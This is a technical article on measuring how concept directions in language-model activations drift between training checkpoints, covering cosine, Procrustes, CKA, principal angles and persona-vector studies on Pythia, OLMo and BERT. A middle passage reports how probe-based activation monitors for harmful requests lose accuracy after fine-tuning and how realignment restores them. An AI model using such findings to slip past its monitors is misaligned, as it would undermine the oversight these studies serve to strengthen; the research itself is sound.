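# Measuring how concept directions drift between checkpoints of one training run

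## Concept directions, checkpoints and what counts as drift

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space that represents some property of the input, such as positive sentiment, harmfulness or sycophancy. Researchers compute these vectors for language models to detect the property, by measuring how far an input's activation points along the vector, or to induce it, by adding the vector to the activations while the model writes. Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Drift is the change in a concept's direction from one checkpoint to a later one. Several measures of drift exist, and they can give very different results for the same two checkpoints because each ignores different kinds of change.

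### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the resulting running sum is called the residual stream. Researchers usually look for concept directions there. The number of entries in each vector, d, is the model's width. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, and three Qwen models, where d is between 3,584 and 5,120.

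A model produces a vector for each token at each layer, so a researcher has to choose which vectors to use. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe two common choices, which are the last token's vector, which can draw on all the text before it, and an average over the whole response. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared directions for the same property at different layers of a single model, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The absolute value of the cosine fell from about 0.5 for layers two apart to nearly the level of random vectors for layers eight apart, although one direction, for a risk-taking persona, changed much less. Researchers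 comparing two checkpoints therefore have to keep the layer and the token rule fixed, because switching layers would usually produce a large difference unrelated to training.

### Checkpoints and open runs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Work on drift depends on open runs, whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished model. EleutherAI's Pythia suite is the standard example. According to *Pythia* (2023), all the models in the suite trained on the data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data used up to that point. A run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs of the smaller Pythia models with new random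 seeds.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a newer and larger family. Its OLMo-3-7B model has a checkpoint for roughly every 4 billion tokens of a run of about 6 trillion. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 of these checkpoints to follow persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits such as evil or sycophantic. They could extract usable vectors after 0.22% of training. In Apertus-8B, the other open model they examined, the earliest available checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through training, so no metric could detect an equally early start there.

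### Two ways to obtain a direction

Both common methods start from inputs that a researcher has labelled as having the concept or lacking it. The mean-difference direction is a subtraction:

v = m₊ − m₋

where m₊ is the mean activation over the inputs with the concept and m₋ the mean over the inputs without it. It points from the centre of one cloud of activations to the centre of the other. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, it retains every property that systematically differs between the two sets. If the harmful prompts in a collection also happen to be longer than the harmless ones, the "harmfulness" direction is partly a length direction, and it can drift because the model's handling of length has changed.

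The other method trains a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the activation x. Its score is

score(x) = w · x + b

where training chooses the weight vector w and the offset b. In logistic regression, the usual form, the estimated probability that the concept is present is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The probe direction is w. Unlike the mean difference, w depends on how the activations spread around their means as well as on where the means lie.

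Researchers often standardise the activations before training a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The weight vector w is then in units specific to that checkpoint, so it can't be compared directly with w from another checkpoint. Tsatsos therefore divides each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate before comparing two probes. This gives a probe that produces the same scores from the raw activations.

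Let s be the earlier checkpoint and t the later one. The matrix X_s holds the activations of n inputs at checkpoint s, with one row per input and one column for each of the d coordinates of the residual stream. X_t holds the activations of the same inputs, in the same order, at checkpoint t. The concept directions are v_s and v_t. A mean-difference direction is a weighted sum of the rows, with weight 1/n₊ on each of the n₊ inputs that have the concept and −1/n₋ on each of the n₋ inputs that lack it. Adding the same vector to every row therefore leaves the direction unchanged, because the vector cancels in the subtraction. If training had multiplied all the activations by a single matrix A, so that X_t = X_s A, the new direction would be v_t = Aᵀ v_s.

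The requirement of identical inputs is easy to break. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built each persona vector from text that the checkpoint itself had written, because they needed examples of the model acting out the trait. Their rows therefore do not match between checkpoints. The content of the text also changed, with sadism becoming more frequent in the "evil" text early in training. Some of the drift they measured may come from changes in the text and some from changes in how the model represents it.

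### Four reasons for two directions to differ

Suppose the activation space has only two dimensions, so each input is a dot on a sheet of paper. The inputs are film reviews, and the concept is positive sentiment.

**The whole space rotates.** Rotating the sheet by 30 degrees moves every dot and leaves v_t at an angle of 30 degrees to v_s, a cosine of 0.87. But the distances between reviews stay the same, and so do the angles between sentiment and every other concept.

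**Some axes stretch.** Suppose v_s is (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the horizontal, and the sheet is stretched to three times its width while its height stays the same. The direction becomes (3, 1), at 18 degrees to the horizontal, and its cosine with v_s is 0.89. If v_s had pointed along the horizontal axis, the same stretch would have lengthened it without turning it.

**The concept moves relative to other content.** Suppose that at checkpoint s, sincere praise is centred at (2, 0) and complaints at (−2, 0). Sarcastic praise, which the researcher labels negative, is also centred at (2, 0) because the model does not distinguish it from sincere praise. There are as many sarcastic reviews as complaints, so the centre of the negative class is (0, 0) and v_s is (2, 0). By checkpoint t, the centre of the sarcastic reviews has moved to (0, −2), while the other two groups have stayed in place. The negative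 centre is now (−1, −1), and v_t is (3, 1). Turning or stretching the sheet could not have caused this change, because the two overlapping centres would have moved together.

**The estimate is noisy.** Suppose the model does not change and the true mean difference is (2, 0). A researcher who estimates it from a small batch of reviews gets (2, 0.5), and a second batch gives (2, −0.5). These two estimates are 28 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.88. If the researcher uses the same reviews at both checkpoints, the two estimates share some of this error, but it is still there.

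The numbers are invented, but they show why an angle is hard to interpret on its own. The sarcasm example is the only one in which the model has learned something new about sentiment, yet it has the smallest angle of the four, 18 degrees. Published angles are hard to interpret too. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, including sentiment, on successive Pythia checkpoints. The angle between the probes of neighbouring checkpoints fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training. The model may have been drifting slowly, or the angle may come mostly from random variation between the two fits.

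There is also no sharp line between a stretch and a change in the concept's meaning within the model. Suppose that the formality of a review runs along the vertical axis, and the stretch increases the angle between sentiment and formality from 45 to 72 degrees. One researcher may call that only a change of units along one axis, while another may call it a real separation of the two concepts.

### A metric is what it ignores

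The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes this choice formally. A similarity measure is invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either set of activations leaves the score unchanged. Such a measure cannot distinguish two sets of activations that differ only by one of those transformations. The claim that a direction is stable therefore has a definite meaning only once we specify which changes to ignore.

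Five metrics recur in work on drift. Raw cosine compares v_s and v_t directly. Two others align the checkpoints before taking the cosine. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that best maps X_s onto X_t, and affine alignment finds the best linear map of any kind, plus a shift. SVCCA and CKA compare the whole matrices X_s and X_t. They don't use the concept labels, so neither measures v itself. The table shows which changes each metric ignores, meaning it would still give a perfect score if X_t were exactly X_s after that change. The cosine rows assume mean-difference directions.

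| Metric | Compares | Positive scaling of all activations | Rotation or reflection | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | v_s and v_t | Ignored | Not ignored | Not ignored |
| Cosine after orthogonal Procrustes | Aligned v_s and v_t | Ignored | Ignored | Not ignored |
| Cosine after affine alignment | Aligned v_s and v_t | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| SVCCA | X_s and X_t | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored only if SVCCA keeps the same subspace |
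| Linear CKA | X_s and X_t | Ignored | Ignored | Not ignored |

The condition on SVCCA comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019). SVCCA discards low-variance directions before comparing representations, and a strong enough stretch changes which directions it discards. Klabunde and colleagues list SVCCA as not invariant to linear maps, without the condition.

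Researchers disagree about how much a metric should ignore. One view is that it should ignore every invertible map, because the next layer of the network could apply the inverse and produce exactly the same output. Kornblith and colleagues would ignore only rotation and overall scale. They argue that invertible maps can affect training even when they don't affect the output. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, so stretching some directions more than others changes what the network would learn next. Rotation can matter too. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Two checkpoints of one run are closer to that case than two unrelated networks are, because their coordinates come from the same initial weights.

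### Who needs the measurement

Some researchers want to know when a concept forms. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) treats a higher cosine between steering vectors from different checkpoints as a sign of greater consistency and a better representation of the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks a probe direction across OLMo's training stages. It finds cosines of at least 0.998 among the post-trained versions and only 0.72 between these and the base model at the 7B size, and concludes that post-training stabilises a direction already present in the base model. But a cosine of 0.72 is an angle of 44 degrees, and without further checks it could reflect any of the four causes above.

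Others want to keep using a probe trained on one checkpoint, perhaps as a monitor for harmful requests, after the model changes. A rotation is a problem for them because the frozen probe does not rotate with the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes trained on two chat models and scored them again after routine updates, using AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Storing the weights at lower precision did little damage to the probes. After fine-tuning with small added weight matrices (LoRA and its variants), AUC fell by at least 0.05 in between 43% and 54% of the cases.

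Tsatsos found that reused probes held up better. Distillation and instruction tuning rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the reused probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This conflicts with Duan's results less than it seems to, because Tsatsos measured these changes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, and Duan's most robust probe was also the one for XSTest. That probe had large drops in about 8% of cases, compared with 57% for a probe that detects personal information. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen model on just 256 refusal examples lowered the performance of standard probes on XSTest by 8.1 points.

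Probe design also affects how well a probe works on later pretraining checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early OLMo-3 checkpoints to predict benchmark performance, a broader target than a single concept. One design, trained at step 200,000, still reached an AUC of about 0.75 on the last checkpoint, while another design's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

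When Duan retrained the failed monitors on the updated models, they regained most of their lost performance, so a linear probe could still read the information. Realigning the activations, without any labels, repaired all 111 of the failures on which he tried it. The same update therefore counts as serious drift if the old probe is applied directly, but as almost none if the activations are aligned first.

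## Why directions from one run share a coordinate system

A raw cosine compares v_s and v_t coordinate by coordinate, so it only makes sense if each coordinate plays roughly the same role in both models. Two networks that start from different random weights fail this condition, even if they end up behaving almost identically. Two checkpoints of one run meet it at first, because the later checkpoint is the earlier one plus a series of small updates, but it is less obvious how long that lasts.

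### One network in many coordinate systems

Every weight matrix that touches a trained transformer's residual stream either writes to it or reads from it. For any rotation Q, we can change each writing matrix so that its output is rotated by Q, and each reading matrix so that it first undoes the rotation. The stream then carries xQ instead of x, but every layer computes exactly what it did before. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share this common rotation, because they all add to or read from one running sum.

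Transformers usually normalise the stream before each layer uses it, so the rotation has to be compatible with that step too. RMSNorm, the usual method in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't change this divisor either, and rotating before or after normalising gives the same result. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on this to rotate models before compressing them to 4-bit numbers.

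RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the next reading matrix can absorb the gains. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries. This removes the part of the vector along the all-ones direction, so a rotation that moves that direction changes the result. But *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that neighbouring matrices can absorb the subtraction, after which any rotation is possible again.

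A network can behave the same way in different coordinates, and its random initial weights largely determine which ones it uses. Developers usually draw these weights from a distribution with no preferred direction, so two runs with different seeds start in unrelated coordinates. Suppose both runs then learned the same function, and their internal representations differed only by a random rotation. The cosine between their sentiment directions would typically be about 1/√d in size, where d is the network's width, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096, even though both runs represent sentiment in the same way.

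Real pairs of networks differ by more than a rotation. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which he treats as separate pretraining runs. He predicted one model's activations from the other's on new text and scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is as good as always guessing the average. Using the activations unchanged gave −0.971. The best rotation raised this to 0.146, and a general linear map raised it to 0.467.

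### Descendants keep their parent's coordinates

By contrast, most coordinates still correspond when one model descends from the other. Sweeney paired the coordinates of two models by how strongly their activations correlate, allowing for sign flips. When further training had produced one model from the other, between 96.2% and 100% of the coordinates paired with their counterparts at the same position. All the coordinates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched those of its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a sibling of its parent, 91.5% matched, and with the older Qwen2-1.5B only 0.2% did.

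Concept directions also worked in the inherited coordinates, though rotating them first sometimes worked better. Sweeney copied a sentiment steering vector unchanged from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to the base version, and it shifted the model's outputs by 0.938 on his scale. Applying a rotation fitted to the two models' activations reduced the effect to 0.794. For transfer from the base version to the mathematics version, rotation raised the effect from 1.176 to 1.342.

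The pairing test can rule out a scrambling of the coordinates but not a moderate rotation, because a coordinate can pair with itself as long as no other coordinate is a better match. If training turned a coordinate by 30 degrees, its correlation with its old self could still be about 0.87, and the remainder could be spread thinly over thousands of others. Sweeney's descendants also came from models that had already finished pretraining, when we expect coordinates to move less than they do early in a run.

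### The continuity theorem and its limits

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, give a formal reason to expect gradual change. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of feature directions, on successive checkpoints of Pythia and other models. Each autoencoder started from the weights of the previous one. This works well only if the activations change little between checkpoints, and their training-step continuity theorem states conditions under which they change little in a single step:

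1. The gradient of the loss, with respect to the weights that feed into the layer, never has a length greater than G.
2. The activations are Lipschitz continuous in those weights with constant L. If the weights move a distance δ, an activation moves by at most Lδ.
3. The learning rate η is below ε/(LG), where ε is the largest change in an activation that we are willing to allow.

The argument is short. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by η times the gradient, a distance of at most ηG. The activation x for a given token and context therefore moves by at most L times that distance:

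‖x_new − x_old‖ ≤ LηG < ε

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. With Adam, a limit on the gradient no longer gives the same limit on the step. In principle, this is easy to fix by replacing ηG with a limit on the length of the actual step. Xu and colleagues note that real training may depart from their assumptions.

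A bigger problem is that the theorem covers only one step. Over n steps, the limit becomes nε. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so if each step can change an activation by 0.1% of its length, 1,000 steps can change it by 100%. The actual change depends on whether the steps point the same way. Suppose each step turns the activations by 0.001 radians. If all the turns are in the same direction, they add up to 57 degrees and the cosine falls to 0.54. If the turns are in independent random directions, they mostly cancel and the total is about √1,000 times one turn, or 2 degrees. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, and in the runs that Xu and colleagues studied, most feature directions did drift substantially.

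The theorem also limits how far activations move, not how far concept directions move. If every activation moves by less than ε, each class mean does too, so the difference between the means moves by less than 2ε. But this difference can be much shorter than the activations, because subtracting the means removes what the two classes share. Suppose the activations have length 100, the mean difference has length 5 and ε is 0.1. One step can then change an activation by at most 0.1% but the concept direction by as much as 4%.

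### Could the whole space rotate slowly?

The training steps would add up to a large rotation only if they turned the space in a consistent direction, and the loss neither encourages nor prevents this. A rotated copy of the network makes the same predictions and has the same loss, so the gradient has no component along a common rotation. Plain gradient descent is therefore not driven to rotate the space, but if other learning rotates it as a by-product, the loss does not reverse the rotation.

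Adam breaks this symmetry. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step has the same size along both axes, so it is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0), whereas rotating the original step would have given (1.4, −0.2). After this step, the two networks are no longer equivalent.

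In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) sorted optimisers by whether they follow the same path, up to a rotation, when the starting weights are rotated. Gradient descent, momentum, Muon and Shampoo do, but Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor do not. He also trained pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. With gradient descent the pairs remained indistinguishable, but with Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. These rotations were inside the heads rather than in the residual stream, but Adam's arithmetic is the same in both places.

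Other experiments show that Adam depends on the choice of coordinate axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse when the researchers rotated its parameter space. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also found that some rotations made training worse, and that rotations mixing a wider set of parameters did more damage.

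Adam also affects individual coordinates of the residual stream. Many transformers have outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) attributes them to optimisers that, like Adam, keep their running averages in the model's own coordinates. Calculating the averages in a rotated basis instead effectively removed the outliers. A coordinate with such large values is easy to recognise from one checkpoint to the next, and a slow rotation would spread those values over other coordinates.

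The normalisation gains also favour particular axes. Sweeney shows that if each gain must stay attached to a single coordinate, the only rotations or reflections allowed are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Signed permutations are discrete, so training cannot move gradually from one to another while the network remains an exact copy of itself. The result requires that no two coordinates have the same gains at every layer, and Sweeney found no such pair in any of five public checkpoints. However, the restriction applies to how we rewrite the weights, not to what the network can compute. If the reading matrices compensate for the gains, every rotation is allowed again.

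None of this guarantees that the coordinates stay fixed. Adam's dependence on the axes can even cause a rotation. The gradient has no component along a common rotation, but Adam rescales the gradient's entries by different amounts, so the resulting step can have such a component. It is reasonable to expect the axes to be more stable under Adam than the symmetry of the loss alone would suggest, especially once large outliers have formed, but researchers have to measure how much the space rotates.

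### Principal angles

One such measurement uses probes with more than two classes. A probe for parts of speech, for example, has a weight vector for each class, and together these vectors span a subspace rather than a single line. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to this case. To calculate them for two checkpoints:

1. Replace the weight vectors at checkpoint s with an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same subspace. Put these vectors in the columns of a matrix U_s, and do the same at checkpoint t to get U_t.
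2. Multiply the two to get M = U_sᵀU_t, which holds the cosine between every basis vector of one subspace and every basis vector of the other.
3. Take the singular values of M. Each is between 0 and 1.
4. Convert each singular value σ to an angle, θ = arccos(σ).

The largest singular value of M is the cosine of the smallest angle between any vector in the first subspace and any vector in the second. The next is the cosine of the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on. For example, when the lid of a box is open by 30 degrees, the lid and the top of the box share the line of the hinge, so the first angle is 0. The second is 30 degrees, so the singular values are 1 and about 0.87.

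For two single directions, M is their cosine and the angle is arccos(|cosine|). The absolute value removes the sign, so a direction and its opposite are 0 degrees apart. Principal angles also don't depend on how the weight vectors are arranged within their subspace. They do change if the activation space rotates between checkpoints, as raw cosine does, so they are its counterpart for larger subspaces. The angle expected by chance depends on the number of classes, because two large subspaces are closer by chance than two lines are.

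### The evidence from repeated BERT runs

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, used principal angles to separate the effect of the initial weights from the effect of the data. They studied MultiBERTs, repeated training runs of BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768. They used 29 published checkpoints from each of five seeds and trained 29 more early checkpoints per seed from the same initial weights. They probed each of the resulting 290 models for nine tasks, from parts of speech to sentiment.

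The researchers did not have the exact original training data, so they trained their own early models on similar but slightly different text. The task subspaces of these models were about 60 degrees from those of the published models, which had the same initial weights. Subspaces from models with different seeds were more than 80 degrees apart at every stage, even though those models had trained on the same data. The researchers concluded that the initial weights affect a model's representations more than minor differences in data do.

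Sixty degrees is still a large angle. Two networks with the same starting point and nearly the same training had clearly moved apart, although they kept some of their common coordinates. Random variation in fitting the probes may account for part of the angle, but it probably isn't the main cause, because the angle between successive checkpoints of one run also includes such variation and was only 5 to 20 degrees at the end of training.

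Within a run, the subspaces moved most in roughly the first hundred steps, then less until about step 1,000. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the probes' performance improved fastest, they moved by around 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. The late figure of 5 to 20 degrees understates how much this movement slowed, because each late angle covers far more training. Checkpoints in the fast phase are 1,000 steps apart, whereas the published checkpoints are tens of thousands of steps apart on average.

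These results have limits here. Each probe used a learned mixture of all the layers, so a subspace could move because the mixture changed. BERT is also small by current standards, and it is trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. Still, the contrast between seeds and shared starting points is what we would expect from the rotation argument.

### Two vision transformers with separate histories

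A more recent comparison shows the same problem in image models. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with the same architecture and width, one trained on Datacomp-XL and the other on LAION-2B. CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, was high in corresponding layers. But the raw cosine between the two models' activations for the same image was extremely low. It rose substantially after orthogonal Procrustes alignment with a rotation estimated from 100 images.

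Because of the mismatch, weight changes from fine-tuning the first model transferred poorly to the second. When Son and colleagues added them directly, the second model's average accuracy on eight image tasks fell from 62.2% to 54.2%. Accuracy rose to 80.0% when they first used five examples per class to align the changes to the second model's coordinates.

They also followed a single model through 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, comparing its activations with those from before fine-tuning. The cosine typically stayed above 0.6. Shared lineage made a large difference here too, but the two comparisons aren't perfectly matched. The separately trained models had different data as well as different histories, and the fine-tuning was much shorter than a full pretraining run. The cosine between whole activations can also be high because all inputs share a large component, which cancels out of a mean-difference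 direction.

### Interpreting a raw cosine within one run

When two checkpoints come from the same run, a high raw cosine between their concept directions is informative. At a width of 4,096, unrelated directions rarely have a cosine beyond about 0.05, so a value of 0.9 is not a coincidence. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, which is the combined effect of any rotation or stretching of the space, change in the concept, and noise. Larger effects could in theory cancel out, but that is unlikely with thousands of dimensions.

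The main exception comes from outlier dimensions. If one coordinate accounts for 90% of the squared length of both directions, with the same sign in each, their cosine will be about 0.9 even if their other coordinates are unrelated. Researchers can check for this by removing the largest coordinates and recalculating the cosine.

A low raw cosine is ambiguous because the concept may have changed its relation to everything else in the model, or the whole space may have rotated and carried the concept with it. Rotation is especially hard to rule out early in training, when the BERT subspaces turned by about 45 degrees every 1,000 steps. A low cosine between models from different seeds is even less informative, because we should expect one whether or not the models represent the concept in the same way.

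## Raw cosine similarity between checkpoints

The formula for raw cosine, the simplest measure of drift, is:

cos(v_s, v_t) = (v_s · v_t) / (‖v_s‖ ‖v_t‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so a vector that doubles in length without turning still has a cosine of 1 with the earlier version.

Cosines close to 1 are easy to misread, and converting them to degrees makes the differences between them easier to see. For a small angle θ in radians, the cosine is about 1 − θ²/2, so its shortfall from 1 grows with the square of the angle. Cosines of 0.998 and 0.98 differ by only 0.018, but the angles are 3.6 and 11.5 degrees, so the second direction has turned about three times as far as the first.

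### Comparing a whole series of checkpoints

Researchers apply the formula to a series of checkpoints in three ways. The most common is to compare each checkpoint with the final one. This shows how much of the final direction was already present at each point in training, but the curve has to end at 1 because the last comparison is between the final direction and itself. The curve also tends to rise before then, even if the direction is changing at random, because later checkpoints have less training left in which the direction can change. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that the direction is converging.

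Researchers can also compare each checkpoint with the next, which shows when the direction moves and how quickly. Or they can calculate the cosine for every pair of checkpoints and arrange the results in a matrix. With 17 checkpoints there are 136 pairs, and comparing them all takes little extra compute once the directions are available. The matrix includes the results of both other methods. If a direction drifts steadily, the cosines fall with distance from the diagonal. If it changes abruptly once, the matrix has two blocks of high values, one for the checkpoints before the change and one for those after it, and low values for pairs that span the change.

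*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* presents matrices of this kind for emotions in Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue. The cosine at layer 28 dropped suddenly near the checkpoints where adding the emotion vector began to change the model's output. For anger, this was about 68% of the way through training. The drops came earlier for emotions that became steerable earlier.

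However, a sudden drop doesn't have to mean a sudden change in the model. The researchers obtained their directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the line along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Suppose these differences vary along two perpendicular lines, one for anger and one for sentence structure. If the variance along the anger line grows from 9 to 11 while the other stays at 10, the PCA direction turns by 90 degrees, although the model has changed only slightly. The researchers describe the early vectors as dominated by noise, so such a switch is plausible. PCA also doesn't determine which end of the line is positive, so unless researchers fix the sign by some rule, the cosine between two checkpoints can be −1 even if the line hasn't moved.

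### Small steps and large distances

A direction can drift far from its starting point even when its similarity between adjacent checkpoints is high. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a rotation of 11.5 degrees from one checkpoint to the next, and these rotations can add up.

If every step turns the direction the same way in a single plane, the angles add up. The total is about 92 degrees after eight steps, which leaves the direction nearly perpendicular to the original, and about 184 degrees after sixteen, which almost exactly reverses it.

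Now suppose that each step goes in a fresh direction, perpendicular to everything that came before. Let u_k be the concept direction at checkpoint k, scaled to length 1, θ the angle of each step and e the new perpendicular direction, also of length 1. Then:

u_(k+1) = cos(θ) u_k + sin(θ) e

If we take the dot product of both sides with the starting direction u_0, the term with e disappears because e is perpendicular to u_0. Each step multiplies the cosine with the starting direction by cos(θ), so after n steps that cosine is cos(θ)ⁿ. With a cosine of 0.98 per step, the cosine after sixteen steps is 0.98¹⁶, or about 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so this is roughly what we would expect from random drift.

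If the true direction doesn't drift but each estimate contains some independent error, estimates from adjacent checkpoints can have a cosine of 0.98, and so can estimates from opposite ends of the run.

| What happens between checkpoints | 1 step apart | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning in one constant direction | 0.98 | 0.70 | −0.03 | −1.00 |
| Turning in fresh perpendicular directions | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
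| No drift, only independent estimation error | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

All three rows have the same adjacent similarity. The only general constraint this places on long-range similarity is that the angle between two checkpoints can't exceed the sum of the angles of the steps between them. At 11.5 degrees per step, that sum passes 180 degrees by the sixteenth step, and the constraint then allows any angle, so researchers have to measure long-range similarity directly.

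### Uneven gaps between checkpoints

The cosine between adjacent checkpoints also depends on how much training separates them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sampled OLMo-3-7B checkpoints densely at the start of training, where they expected persona vectors to form, and sparsely later. The smallest gap is about 4 billion tokens (38 to 42 billion), and the largest is 2.9 trillion (3.0 to 5.9 trillion). The last two checkpoints, at 6.0 and 6.1 trillion tokens, are about 100 billion apart.

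Such a series can show a jump in similarity even if the rate of drift never changes. Suppose the cosine across the gap of 2.9 trillion tokens is 0.90, and the next gap is 29 times shorter. If each step of the drift is perpendicular to all earlier ones, the cosine across the shorter gap will be 0.90 to the power of 1/29, or 0.996. If the direction turns steadily in one plane, the cosine will be 0.9999. In either case, the direction would seem to settle abruptly at the end of training on a graph of similarity between adjacent checkpoints.

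At the start of the run, uneven spacing has the opposite effect. The early gaps are the shortest, so any drift across them happened within very little training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that the vectors moved most between early checkpoints, so the difference in drift per token must be even greater than the difference in their graph of adjacent cosines. The graph plots training on a logarithmic scale, so the first 1% of the tokens takes up more than a third of the axis.

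The simplest remedy is to compare pairs of checkpoints separated by equal amounts of training. OLMo's regular checkpoints make this possible for most of the run. Where it isn't possible, researchers can at least report each cosine with the amount of training between its two checkpoints.

### How far persona vectors move during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each trait they wrote five pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex, one with the trait and one with its opposite. They combined these with 20 situations, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and had the checkpoint continue the text. Another language model scored the continuations from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those that passed 50 for both coherence and expression of the intended character. The persona vector is the mean-difference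 direction between the two sets of text.

At the earliest usable checkpoint, the vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final pretraining directions, an angle of 73 degrees. This cosine rose steadily at later checkpoints, while the cosine between adjacent checkpoints stayed high throughout, so the vectors changed a lot overall but only slightly from one checkpoint to the next.

Even so, adding the early vectors to the activations of the fully post-trained model shifted its output towards the trait. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors built from the same text with shuffled labels. The researchers conclude that the same direction persists through every later stage of training.

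That conclusion is stronger than the geometry supports. A unit vector that has a cosine of 0.3 with the final direction has a component of 0.3 along that direction and 0.95 perpendicular to it. To steer the post-trained model towards evil, the researchers added a vector 55% as long as a typical activation. At a cosine of 0.3, this moves the activation along the final direction by about 16% of its typical length, which may be enough to change the output. Vectors from later checkpoints generally steered more strongly, as we would expect if the overlap matters. Successful steering shows that some part of the early vector still affects the later model, but most of the vector may have changed.

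The perpendicular part might also contribute. In a separate test, the researchers extracted three evil vectors from OLMo, one each from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The cosine between any two was below 0.5, but each vector made the model's output more evil. Changing the style of the prompts therefore turned the direction by more than 60 degrees without any training. Several different directions can produce evil text, so a low cosine between two checkpoints doesn't show that the model has lost the earlier direction.

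Some of the apparent drift may also come from estimation error. Early checkpoints produced fewer texts that passed the filter, so their vectors were computed from smaller samples. This would lower the early cosines even if the underlying direction were constant. The researchers also replaced GPT-4.1-mini, the model that scored the texts, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For all four traits, the new vector had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the old one. The choice of scoring model therefore matters little, but this test did not measure how much the vectors would vary with new prompts or new text.

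The researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, using 15 checkpoints from 210 billion to 15 trillion tokens, and found less drift. They reasonably attribute this to the late start of the Apertus series. Ten of the 17 OLMo checkpoints come before 210 billion tokens, when OLMo's vectors moved fastest. As a share of training, the first Apertus checkpoint corresponds to about 85 billion tokens in OLMo, so a fairer comparison would leave out the OLMo checkpoints before that point.

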